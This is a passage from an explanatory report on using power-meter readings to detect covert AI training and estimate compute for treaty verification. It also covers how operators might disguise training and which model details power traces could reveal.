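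A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so with a false-alarm rate of one per cent, an innocent facility would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combine evidence from successive periods. They compare each period's score with 5,000 scores from innocent periods and calculate p, roughly the share that are at least as high. They then convert p into a measure of evidence, 1/(2√p), which is 5 when p is 0.01 and 0.5 when p is 1. The test multiplies these values together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five periods in a row with p = 0.01 would be enough, since 5<sup>5</sup> is 3,125. If training outscored all 5,000 innocent periods each time, the alarm would come after two periods, or ten minutes.

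The combined test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days, consistent with its target of one in 1,000. That is a large improvement, but a treaty would cover many sites for years. If inspectors restarted the test every morning at 300 innocent facilities, they should still expect about 110 false alarms a year. They would probably have to restart it fairly often, because evidence accumulated over weeks of innocent work would delay the alarm if a training run began later.

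### How good does the meter have to be?

Detection requires at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, and fails abruptly below that rate. In the simulations, the detection rate fell to 33% at one reading a second, and the detector did no better than chance at one reading every two seconds.

Two readings a second can represent frequencies only up to 1 Hz, though, and half of the simulated training runs cycle faster than that. The detector still finds them because of aliasing, which makes a 1.3 Hz cycle appear at 0.7 Hz, inside the searched band. This works only if the meter doesn't filter out fast fluctuations before sampling. Many measuring instruments do, because aliasing is normally a nuisance. With a sharp anti-alias filter, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole band. An inspector would be sensible to ask for 10 or 20,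 which is still a low rate for grid instruments.

The averaging window matters as much as the sampling rate. Averaging over a window of τ seconds multiplies a smooth swing of frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If each reading averages power over half a second, about 64% of a 1 Hz swing survives. Over one second, each reading covers one full cycle, so the swing averages out. The detection rate with that one-second window fell to 32%, even with 20 readings a second. An ordinary household meter, with its 15-minute readings, would average over about 900 cycles.

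Even a good meter can't detect power swings that are lost before they reach it. Transformers, power supplies and other equipment between the chips and the meter may weaken some frequencies more than others. In the simulations, losing half the swing hardly affected the detection rate, but losing nearly all of it close to the training frequency roughly halved the rate.

### Measurements closer to the chip

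Two other teams have tested real hardware, with meters much closer to the chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second, while the chip trained or ran 17 language models and did 25 other kinds of work, such as sorting numbers. A classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples, sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not learned from. A program that always answered "training" would have scored 55%.

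This result does not confirm the facility detector, because the two rely on different signals. A single chip doesn't pause to communicate with other chips, and the probe can't register changes slower than 34 Hz anyway. The classifier mainly detects the chip updating the model's parameters. That step depends more on moving data in and out of memory than on calculation, so it draws less power and has a distinctive spectrum. Much of this detail probably never reaches the facility's input cable. As Cheerla notes, a chip can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply evens out the input current over one or two mains cycles.

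The recordings of inference are also unusual because they cover only the reading of prompts, with the same batch sizes as in training, and not the generation of answers. This makes the test harder in one way, because a training iteration begins with the same computation. But it leaves out much of what a chip does when it serves users, so the 97% may not hold for a commercial service.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used counters built into the chips to read nine values once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the traffic in and out of the chip. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop model to the B200, with at most eight chips working together. The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second periods overall. It wrongly flagged 3.1% of the periods without training, which would mean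 almost 90 false alarms a day for a chip that did no training, if the rate held in practice.

The researchers also trained the classifier on eight of the nine chip types and tested it on ordinary work running on the ninth, repeating this for each type. Its accuracy was at least 99.4% for data-centre chips and 100% for consumer ones. Household NILM researchers have struggled for years to get such results in homes their models weren't trained on. Chip counters have an advantage, though, because they measure one device at a time and record much more than its power.

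| Study | Point of measurement | Readings per second | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | 1, for nine quantities | 1,404 real runs, up to 8 chips | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one chip | 10 million | 930 real recordings, 1 chip | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Facility's input cable | 20 (at least 2) | Simulated load traces, 200 of each kind | At least 96% detection, 1% false alarms |

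The percentages in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. An inspector who measures farther from the chip needs far fewer devices and less trust in the operator's hardware, but gets poorer signals and therefore weaker evidence. A facility meter is the most practical of the three, but nobody has yet published a test of one on a real AI facility.

Rahman and Tajdari made one small comparison between a chip's own power counter and an outside meter by running 49 kinds of work on a desktop computer plugged into a household smart plug. During ordinary work, the plug measured about 76 watts for the rest of the computer plus 0.97 watts for each watt the chip reported, with a correlation of 0.90. Some attempts at disguise made the rest of the computer work much harder, which the plug measured and the chip's counters did not. An outside meter can therefore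 detect activity that the chip's counters miss, at least when the meter serves only one computer.

### When the operator tries to hide the training

All three teams also tried to fool their own detectors. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight strategies at 46 settings, and the tracker still detected at least 95% of the five-minute traces at 43 of them. The best disguise they found hid 73% of the traces, but the test that combines evidence over time detected 44% of the runs disguised this way within an hour and 87% within a day. For most of the remaining 13%, the evidence wasn't growing on average, so watching for longer would not have helped.

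That disguise made the model learn less efficiently, though it didn't slow the computers down. In an experiment with a small language model, the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. The model had 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading model has, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open whether the penalty would be the same at full scale. A state that badly wanted a secret model might accept a penalty that large, but a large training run would then take nearly twice as long on the same chips, giving the inspector's other methods more time to detect it.

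Measurements on real chips support the same conclusion. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a 30-day run would take between 42 and 98 days. When the classifier was trained on other disguises but not the one being tested, it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. It detected the hardest one between 48% and 88% of the time. The researchers then added a rule aimed at that disguise, which raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

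Rahman and Tajdari measured an average accuracy of 95.2% on unfamiliar disguises, or 92.2% when they included attacks by someone who had studied the classifier's inner workings. In the worst case, accuracy was 43%. Once the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. Gargiulo and Kulp give the accuracy on unfamiliar disguises as 98.2%, but that figure is for the whole collection.

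This last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers invented both the disguises and the defences. A real operator would not give the inspector examples of a new disguise. But the operator couldn't easily tell whether a disguise was working, and would have to keep it up for the weeks or months of a large training run.

### How far can an inspector trust an alarm?

The greatest weakness of the facility result is that Ko and Zhu simulated both the training load and the load they compared it with. The training load has some support from measurements. They took its frequency, the length of its phases and the 30% drop in power from published studies, and chose the frequency range partly because grid monitoring had linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz. They say that measurements from the newest data centres are not public. Choukse and colleagues describe deeper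 drops, almost to idle power, which would make training easier to detect.

The inference load has much weaker support. Ko and Zhu left inference out of their model because they considered it intermittent, small and mostly located elsewhere. Kimpson and colleagues based their inference load on how serving software schedules work, but did not check it against a measured load trace. They assumed that inference has no steady rhythm, so it isn't surprising that a detector of steady rhythms separates it from training so well. The false-alarm rate at a real facility could be much higher than 1%, and the simulation can't show how much higher.

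Some loads other than training do have a steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several, including inference requests arriving in regular waves, a repetitive program unrelated to AI, and an oscillating power controller. They tested three classifiers more elaborate than the line tracker, and each labelled at least 97% of these load traces as training. The controller case is realistic, because the researchers measured a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz on a real NVIDIA A100 that came from the chip's own power management and appeared whenever the load varied. This may matter less in a large facility, where the oscillations from separate controllers should drift out of step and partly cancel. Large batches of inference, such as a company testing a new model on thousands of questions, could also repeat regularly enough to be mistaken for training.

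The power draw of data centres that do no AI work can also oscillate. Cheerla describes an oscillation of nearly 15 Hz that lasted two hours in Dominion's area, which a facility's owner traced to its backup power equipment. That frequency is far above the searched band, but a slower fault of the same kind could fall within it. Dominion's 0.4 Hz swing lies within both the band and the range of the A100's power controller, so an inspector could not tell from the frequency alone whether a training run or a controller caused it.

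Better instruments won't completely solve the problem of telling training from other work. A program could carry out every step of training and then throw away the updated parameters. It would draw the same power as real training without producing a model, so no power meter could distinguish the two. An operator has little reason to run such a program, but the possibility shows that an alarm is evidence only of a training-like rhythm, and someone must still find the cause. Inspectors could keep a list of known innocent rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their detectors, or compare the alarm with the operator's declared work. Compiling the list would require access to the facility, and an operator who knew what was on it could make training imitate a listed rhythm.

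The detector may also miss undisguised training because it doesn't search below 0.3 Hz, which corresponds to iterations of about 3.3 seconds. Chatterjee and colleagues put the cycle at 0.1 to 1 Hz, and *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* assumes iterations of one to ten seconds, which gives the same range. In the production job that Choukse and colleagues show, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, but they add that power drops may come tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. The largest runs, which matter most for a treaty, could therefore have cycles too slow for the detector to find.

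A slow cycle with sharp edges also produces harmonics at multiples of its frequency, and the tracker might find one of those instead. Kimpson and colleagues did not test this, and they make no claims about runs outside the band. An inspector could search lower frequencies, but a 16-second frame doesn't contain one full cycle of a 20-second iteration. Longer frames would solve that problem but make it harder to follow a line whose frequency changes. The method also covers only synchronous training. Choukse and colleagues mention asynchronous methods, which avoid the shared pause but have tended to produce less accurate models.

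A fairly simple experiment could settle some of these doubts. A cooperative operator could run known training and inference jobs on a few hundred chips while researchers recorded the power at the chips and at an outside meter. Kimpson and colleagues plan such a study but don't yet have the equipment. Until someone does it, their 96% is best read as a sign that the method is worth testing properly.

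### How much of this is NILM?

Like Hart's method for homes, the facility detector recognises an activity from outside by its load signature. It relies on repetition, as Hart did to pick out a refrigerator. Its search for the best path is related to the hidden Markov models that household researchers use, but its hidden state is the current frequency of the training cycle.

But the tracker doesn't break the total load down into its parts, which is the central task of NILM. It has no list of devices, doesn't match rises in power with falls, and can't determine how many chips are training or how much power they use. It also doesn't need recordings of the particular training run, whereas the television experiments needed copies of the films. To set its threshold, it needs only a good record of the site's power use during work other than AI training, though the inspector may have to rely on the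 operator's word that the record includes no training.

The two classifiers that work close to the chip are more like modern NILM, since they learn load signatures from labelled examples. They have the same weakness with unfamiliar cases, but here the operator may have designed those cases. Telling training from inference is also harder than telling a kettle from a fan heater. A household program can separate the two appliances by how long they run, but a long batch of regular inference and a training run may both last for days at the same frequency.

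## Can energy readings show how much computing was done?

A treaty that capped computing would need a total of the operations performed, but a meter measures only the energy they used. Household meters provide the total needed for billing, but they have the same weakness for other purposes. No reading shows how many loads of washing a family did in a month, because a hot wash uses much more energy than a cold one.

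### The same energy, different amounts of computing

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power with a short equation:

P = r × F + P<sub>0</sub>

P is the power in watts, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy each operation takes, in joules. The overhead, P<sub>0</sub>, is power that doesn't depend on the computing, such as cooling and leakage inside the chip. Over a given period, the total energy is the energy per operation times the number of operations, plus the overhead energy. An inspector who knew r and P<sub>0</sub> could work out the number of operations, but the meter measures only the total energy.

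Suppose a chip runs for 1,000 seconds with an overhead of 60 watts, which comes to 60 kilojoules. The meter would record the same total in both of these cases (a picojoule, pJ, is a trillionth of a joule):

1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations × 2.0 pJ + 60 kJ = 300 kJ

2.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations × 1.2 pJ + 60 kJ = 300 kJ

The chip does two-thirds more computing in the second case. A more accurate meter would not help, because both totals are already exact.

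On an NVIDIA A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (pJ) per operation for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. They ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory location, and the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 pJ. The format changed it by a factor of 13.5, the data by 1.88 and the memory location by only 1.04, though location would probably matter more for work that uses memory heavily. The researchers could not control the chip's voltage, which also affects the energy used, so they took a factor of about 1.5 for it from published physics.

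A chip can use different amounts of energy for the same operations, because its circuits use energy when bits switch between 0 and 1, and some data cause more switching. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when it did one multiplication with different values. The run with random values was also about 4% slower, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), so it used roughly 74% more energy per operation.

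Ordinary training jobs also differ in how much energy they use per operation. *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures* (2026) compares seven image models trained on the same two chips with the same data. The largest model in its table needs 79 times as many operations per image as the smallest, but training it took only 19 times as much energy. Some of that difference probably comes from overhead, which the meter can't separate from computing.

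### The largest amount a meter cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues use β for the largest amount of undeclared computing that the energy total cannot rule out. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same period at full speed in the declared number format. A β of 0 would mean that the total rules out any undeclared computing, while a β of 0.5 would mean that undeclared work equal to half the machine's capacity could be missed.

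Their calculation gives the inspector a perfect meter and assumes that some other method has confirmed that the declared work ran in its declared format. The inspector still knows the energy per declared operation only as a range, from r<sub>low</sub> to r<sub>high</sub>. To avoid accusing an honest operator, the inspector has to accept any total up to what the declared work would use at r<sub>high</sub>, with the highest plausible overhead. If the work really took r<sub>low</sub> and the overhead was at its lowest, the gap between the two totals is energy that nobody has accounted for. Dividing this gap by the least energy an undeclared operation could take, r<sub>u</sub>, gives the largest number of undeclared operations it could have powered. As a fraction of capacity, the energy limit is:

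β<sub>energy</sub> = [h × (r<sub>high</sub> − r<sub>low</sub>) + ΔP<sub>0</sub> / F<sub>max</sub>] / r<sub>u</sub>

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, ΔP<sub>0</sub> is the width of the range for the overhead, and F<sub>max</sub> is the machine's top speed in the declared format. For the A100, the overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts. At 312 trillion operations a second, that is 0.13 pJ per operation. An undeclared operation used at least 0.51 pJ. If the declared work uses 42% of capacity, the energy limit is (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.13) / 0.51, or about 1.16.

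Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least the share h of the period, so at most 1 − h remains. An A100 can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit integers as on 16-bit numbers, so the remaining time could hold up to 2 × (1 − h) of the machine's declared capacity. This is why β can exceed 1. The smaller of the two limits applies:

| Share of capacity declared | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
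|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

As the amount of declared work increases, the energy total becomes more uncertain, but the chip has less capacity left for other work. The worst case occurs at 42% utilization, which is not unusual for training. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) measured an average of 28% on an A100 at their largest batch size, and at that level the formula gives about 0.86. However, not all of the remaining capacity would be available for other work, because a chip loses part of it while waiting for memory.

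### What the A100 measurements showed

A β of 1.16 means that the energy total cannot rule out undeclared work, even if that work involved more operations than the chip could perform in the entire period in its declared format. This figure is an upper limit, and probably too high, because it sets three uncertain quantities to their extremes at once and uses the manufacturer's top speeds. With the speeds that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the worst case falls to 0.91. It falls to 0.66 if the undeclared work must use 16-bit numbers, as serious training probably would.

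To find out how much of this uncertainty is real, the researchers compared pairs of ten-second runs with the same declared work. One run in each pair also included undeclared computing, and they checked whether its energy stayed within the normal scatter of the other run. The largest undeclared amount that passed was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, with less than 1% to spare. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even the lower figure is far too large for a strict cap.

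The range of estimates could be wider at a real facility. Kimpson and colleagues read the energy from a counter on the chip, whereas an outside meter would also register cooling and power conversion losses, which add to the uncertain overhead. An operator who could vary the voltage would widen the range further. The researchers tested only A100s and have not extended the formula to many chips sharing one meter.

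Total energy use does at least limit how much hardware a site can be running. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 1,000 H100 chips or their equivalent draw about 1 megawatt and 10,000 draw about 10 megawatts. A site that averages 1 megawatt is therefore not running 10,000 of them at full load.

### What further checks would require

If the inspector knows more, β falls. The last column of this table shows how long 10,000 A100s would take to perform 10<sup>26</sup> undeclared operations, the reporting threshold in the former US executive order. It is only an illustration, since it applies the single-chip figure to every chip. If they did no other work, the same chips would need about a year.

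| Condition, added to those above it | β | Years to 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Declared number format confirmed | 1.16 | 0.9 |
| Declared work re-run on the inspector's chips, with clock speed and memory use known | 0.34 | 3 |
| Undeclared work limited to a kind already measured | 0.071 | 14 |
| Chip warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 | 17 |

Re-running the declared work lets the inspector measure its energy per operation instead of assuming a range. The inspector needs the program, the model's parameters and the actual data, which for a commercial service includes customers' requests. These are what an operator is most entitled to keep secret. A cluster that both sides trust, as Baker and colleagues propose, might keep them on site, but it would need chips like the operator's. Measurements on four A100s agreed to within 2% to 3%. The β of 0.34 assumes that the two sides' hardware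 differs by 0.05 pJ per operation. If it differed by 0.2 pJ, as chips from different makers might, β would be about 0.54.

The inspector also has to know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, because their voltage changes with it. Without the clock speed, re-running achieves almost nothing and β stays near 1. The chip could report its clock speed, the facility could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up. Kimpson and colleagues consider none of these ready for use. Using the chip's report would mean relying on the operator's hardware, which an outside meter was supposed to avoid. Locking the clock would stop the operator from adjusting speed to save energy, and an antenna might pick up more than the clock speed.

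The largest proportional fall, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming, rather than checking, that any undeclared work resembles two configurations of a language-model component that the researchers measured while it processed real text. These took at least 2.53 pJ per operation, five times the previous figure of 0.51 pJ. The assumption has some justification, because the lower figure came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. But Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computing uses as much energy per operation as their two examples, and an inspector cannot confirm what undeclared work consists of.

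The last step also assumes that the chip was busy throughout, which excludes the low overhead of a cold, idle chip. About 70% of the remaining 0.059 is uncertainty about overhead, and a trusted on-site reading of the overhead would lower β to 0.030. Such a reading would probably reveal much less about the operator's models than re-running the work would. It would be a useful addition only once the more intrusive conditions were in place.

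### Estimates that rely on cooperation

Developers already estimate their training computation for regulators. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations counts as a potential systemic risk unless shown otherwise. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to make the estimate. The hardware-based approach multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. The parameter-based approach uses the size of the model and its training data, and for a typical language model it counts about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Neither approach needs a power meter. The European Commission's guidelines accept an error of up to 30% in these estimates, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose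 AI Models* (2025).

Power readings from an honest developer might just meet that standard. Enskat and Wiesner carried out almost 3,000 training runs on six chip models and predicted each chip's power from the share of its top speed it reached. Fitting a single straight line for each chip model gave an average error of around 10%. Fitting separate lines for each number format and batch size reduced the error to around 1%, though the researchers measured this on the same runs they had used to fit the lines.

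An inspector would have to use such a line in reverse, to estimate computing from power, which makes the percentage error larger. The average error for the A100 was 11%, or about 34 watts at the 307 watts it drew with the largest batches. On the fitted line, each percentage point of top speed adds only 4.49 watts, so an error of 34 watts corresponds to 7.5 points. For a chip running at 28% of its top speed, an error of that size is more than a quarter of the computing it is doing.

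Energy readings are a much less reliable guide to the amount of computing when batches are small. Between the smallest and largest batch sizes, the computing rate rose by a factor of 36 to 72, depending on the chip, while power at most doubled. With one example per batch, the A100 ran at 0.4% of its top speed and still drew 189 watts. These were all honest training runs. Enskat and Wiesner expect their line to work even less well for inference that generates text one token at a time, because moving data then limits the speed more than arithmetic does.

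*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) estimates the energy use of whole servers, based on measurements from machines with eight H100 chips. Its model predicts average power from the number of operations in each training iteration, then multiplies by the known length of the run to get the energy. The average error was 11% on the jobs used to build the model and 5.4% on four others. Assuming that each server drew its rated power gave an error of 37% on the original jobs, because even the most demanding ones averaged no more than 76% of rated power.

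This model also works poorly in reverse, when estimating computation from energy. One GPT-3 training job performed about 41 times as many operations per iteration on each server as a Llama fine-tuning job, yet the two drew 7.67 and 7.73 kilowatts. Their iterations may have differed greatly in length, so these figures don't compare computing speeds, but they do show how much the energy estimate depends on the developer's account of the job. Power readings can expose a gross mistake in an honest developer's declaration, but a dishonest developer could falsify the details that make the estimate accurate. In that case, Kimpson and colleagues' range of 0.41 to 1.16 is a better guide to what an inspector would know.

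### The kind of work is easier to establish than the amount

These difficulties don't apply to recognising training, which the simulated detector of Kimpson and colleagues did in at least 96% of cases. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current of one real H200 chip during permitted work and tested whether a program could flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, and it doesn't estimate how many operations the training involved.

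A training run can be recognized from the pattern of its load trace, but an estimate of how much computing was done depends on the trace's overall level. If every operation in the run took half as much energy, the swings in power would be smaller but would come at the same times. A detector could still follow them, but an estimate based on total energy would be wrong by a factor of up to two. The inspector could also count the swings, since a training cycle of 0.5 Hz amounts to 43,200 iterations a day. However, the inspector would still need the operator's word or some other check to establish the number of operations in each iteration.

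## Which technical secrets could the same readings reveal?

Household readings collected for billing can also reveal when people are home and, under favourable conditions, which film they are watching. A treaty meter that takes several readings a second to detect training would likewise reveal more than the treaty needs, including how long the operator's training runs last, how often they fail and how large its models are. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) note in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose their facilities' power loads, which they consider business-sensitive.

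What a load trace might reveal depends largely on how fine its readings are:

| Timescale | Details that might show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | Start, length and interruptions of a run; daily demand for inference | Operators and grid engineers describe these changes in facility load |
| Minutes | Checkpoints, evaluations, restarts | Abrupt drops measured in part of a large training site |
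| Seconds | Time per training iteration, and from it the product of model size and batch size | Facility meters can record such cycles; the step to model design is only arithmetic |
| Far below a second | Layers and other details of a model's structure, sometimes its parameters | Measurements on or beside a chip |

### Runs, failures and checkpoints

Training keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for days to months, while the load from inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026). So even hourly averages of a site's power use would probably show when a large training run began and ended, if the run used most of the site. A rival could use the end date to guess the new model's release date.

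Much of the public detail about large training runs comes from Meta, which described how it trained its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, each rated at 700 watts. The chips alone could draw about 11.5 megawatts, so an outsider could roughly estimate their number from the facility's power draw.

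Interruptions might be more sensitive. In synchronous training, one failed chip can force the whole job to restart. Meta counted 466 interruptions in a 54-day run, about one every three hours, and only 47 were planned. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. A state training on its own new chips might not want a rival to know how often they fail. However, a load trace would not easily show why a run had stopped, since a faulty chip and a software bug can both idle the whole cluster.

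Runs also pause to save checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can resume. Meta's paper, in a passage Willison quotes, describes power changes of tens of megawatts when all the chips wait for a checkpoint or a whole job starts or stops. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a NERC measurement of a 50-megawatt block within a 200-megawatt training site. At its fastest, the power changed at a rate that would shift about half the block's load in a quarter of a second. A meter could easily record such a change.

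The spacing of checkpoints shows how much work the operator is prepared to lose in a failure. If the chips pause while a checkpoint is saved, an outsider who knew the storage speed could use the length of the pause to estimate how much data the checkpoint contained, which grows with the size of the model. Meta's storage system could write 2 terabytes a second continuously, and each chip saved at most 4 gigabytes. If every chip saved that much and waited for the write to finish, the pause would last about 33 seconds. But Meta tried to keep these pauses short, and the estimate would be unreliable if chips resumed work before the write finished.

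Vercellino and colleagues recorded the power use of two benchmark jobs on up to 64 H100 chips, reading the chips' own counters ten times a second. One job fine-tuned a language model and the other trained an image generator. With 64 chips, the image job's power ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts, and it swung especially widely when the program paused training to evaluate the model by generating images. The language model's evaluations were much quicker. Average power rose in proportion to the number of servers in both jobs, so the two differed mainly in the shape of their power traces. This is good evidence that different kinds of model can produce recognisably different traces, but two examples don't show that an outsider could identify an unfamiliar model from its trace.

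A facility that only runs inference has commercial secrets too, such as how busy its service is. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, found that the timing of requests shaped inference power more than any other factor they varied. Their second-by-second predictions of power from request logs had a median correlation of 0.83 with the measurements. They did not try to infer request activity from power readings. That would be harder at busy times, because once the chips are close to their power limit, additional requests make users wait longer but hardly raise the load.

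### What the time per iteration reveals

The most interesting technical detail at the scale of seconds is the length of the training cycle. The rule of six operations per parameter for each token links it to the design of the run:

6 × N × B ≈ C × S × u × T

On the left, N is the number of parameters and B is the batch size in tokens, so the product is the number of operations that one iteration needs. On the right, C is the number of chips, S is each chip's peak speed, and u is utilisation, the share of that speed that goes into useful operations. T is the time per iteration.

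The Llama 3 figures from 2024 provide an example. Meta gives the batch size as 16 million tokens, and its detailed settings multiply out to 16.8 million. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in the relevant number format. Meta reached 41% of that, or about 400 trillion, with 16,384 chips:

- Operations needed: 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million ≈ 4.08 × 10<sup>19</sup>
- Operations per second: 16,384 × 400 trillion ≈ 6.55 × 10<sup>18</sup>
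- Time per iteration: about 6.2 seconds, or 0.16 Hz

The rule of six leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another. NVIDIA's benchmark page lists about 9% more operations for the same model, which would lengthen the iteration to about 6.8 seconds. In a log on the same page, the model took 12.8 seconds per iteration with only about an eighth of Meta's batch. NVIDIA's cluster was evidently much slower overall, so an outsider can infer little from an iteration time without knowing roughly how much computing power the cluster has.

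Meter readings could reveal the iteration time of Meta's run even though its frequency, 0.16 Hz, would be well below the 0.3 Hz at which the detector of Kimpson and colleagues starts searching. The meter would still record the slow cycle, and anyone with the readings could look for it later. A five-minute load trace can separate frequencies about 0.003 Hz apart, or 2% of 0.16 Hz. If the cycle is visible, an outsider could probably measure its length more accurately than any other quantity in the equation except the chips' published peak speed.

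Even with every quantity on the right-hand side known, the equation gives only the product of model size and batch size. All of these combinations would produce the same 6.2-second iteration on Meta's cluster at the same utilisation:

| Batch size (million tokens) | Model size (billion parameters) |
|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,620 |
| 8.4 | 810 |
| 16.8 | 405 |
| 33.6 | 203 |

A rival who learned either the batch size or the size of the model could use the readings to calculate the other. An employee might let slip the batch size, or the company might later publish the model, which would allow the rival to calculate the batch size, a part of the training recipe. Developers also tend to choose batch sizes by repeated doubling, which leaves fewer plausible combinations of model size and batch size.

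In practice the estimate would be less exact, because an outsider would have to guess the utilisation. Meta's ranged from 38% to 43% over three stages of training. Someone who knew the batch size, but knew only that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, would estimate that the model had about 300 to 490 billion parameters. Power readings would not narrow this range much, since Kimpson and colleagues found that they constrain the amount of computing only weakly. The uncertainty that makes a computing cap hard to enforce also gives the operator's secrets some protection.

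The formula also counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. Mixture-of-experts models use different small subsets of their parameters for different tokens. One of the models that Wang and colleagues tested has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, so the calculation would miss most of them.

Changes during a run are easier to interpret than absolute values, because the size of the model normally stays fixed. If the number of chips and their utilisation also stay the same, an iteration that takes twice as long means the batch size has doubled. Meta raised its batch size from 4 million to 8 million and then 16 million tokens, according to a summary by dblalock (2024). On 16,384 chips, the last increase would have lengthened the iteration from about 3.1 to 6.2 seconds.

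Meta also added chips as training went on, as Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*. With 8,192 chips and the largest batch, the formula gives an iteration of 11.6 seconds. Doubling the chips would shorten that to 6.2 seconds but roughly double the power. A meter records both changes, so an outsider could probably tell a larger cluster from a smaller batch.

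A treaty that capped training computation would need only the product of model size and batch size, which determines the operations per iteration. At 4.08 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per iteration and about 13,900 iterations a day, a run would reach Llama 3's total of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 67 days without interruption. An operator could therefore declare the operations per iteration and keep the model size and batch size secret. But an exact declaration would remove the uncertainty about utilisation, and a rival who then guessed the batch size correctly could estimate the model's size much more accurately.

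### Does the design of a run change its load trace?

The most systematic evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who recorded 1,788 fine-tuning runs, most of them on four chips, at about ten readings a second, varying one setting at a time. Larger models and larger batches made each iteration longer. They also generally raised the power until the chips approached their limit, after which extra work took more time but hardly any more power. The power level would therefore reveal little about the size of a model that keeps its chips fully busy.

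Other settings affected the shape of the trace. An iteration often processes several smaller batches in turn before updating the model, and each can appear as a separate rise in power. Power rose and fell together on all four chips when each held a full copy of the model, but rose on one chip after another when the researchers divided the model's layers among them. Checkpoint pauses were longest when a run updated the whole model and shorter when it trained only a small set of added parameters.

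The researchers also found that the energy used per iteration followed the number of operations almost exactly, with an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.992. This suggests that an outsider could estimate the product of model size and batch size without knowing utilisation, by multiplying average power by iteration time and converting the resulting energy into operations. However, the result is for one fine-tuning method on one type of chip. Energy per operation varies too much between setups to safely reuse a calibration from another one, so the outsider would need a similar calibration for the rival's own setup.

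Several of Wang and colleagues' measures would be poor clues to model size. The regularity of the power fluctuations had no consistent relationship with it, and the speed of power changes did not rise steadily with it. The researchers always knew the settings and studied their effect on power, but did not test whether anyone could infer model size from an unlabelled trace. Their readings came from the chips' own sensors, and they leave facility-level measurements to future work.

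### Secrets that show only near the chip

A model's internal structure is a more valuable secret than its size, and researchers have extracted it from power measurements. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) summarises attacks that recovered layer types, other design settings and parameters. Some used physical probes on processors, including small embedded ones, while others used readings from Intel's and NVIDIA's power-monitoring software. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) surveys the wider field, which began largely with attempts to steal encryption keys.

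*Energon* (2025) comes closest to the models that matter here because its experiments ran transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on data-centre chips. The power traces differed visibly with the number of layers and the number of attention heads, which relate one part of a text to another. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite attacks that reconstructed users' text by working out which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active.

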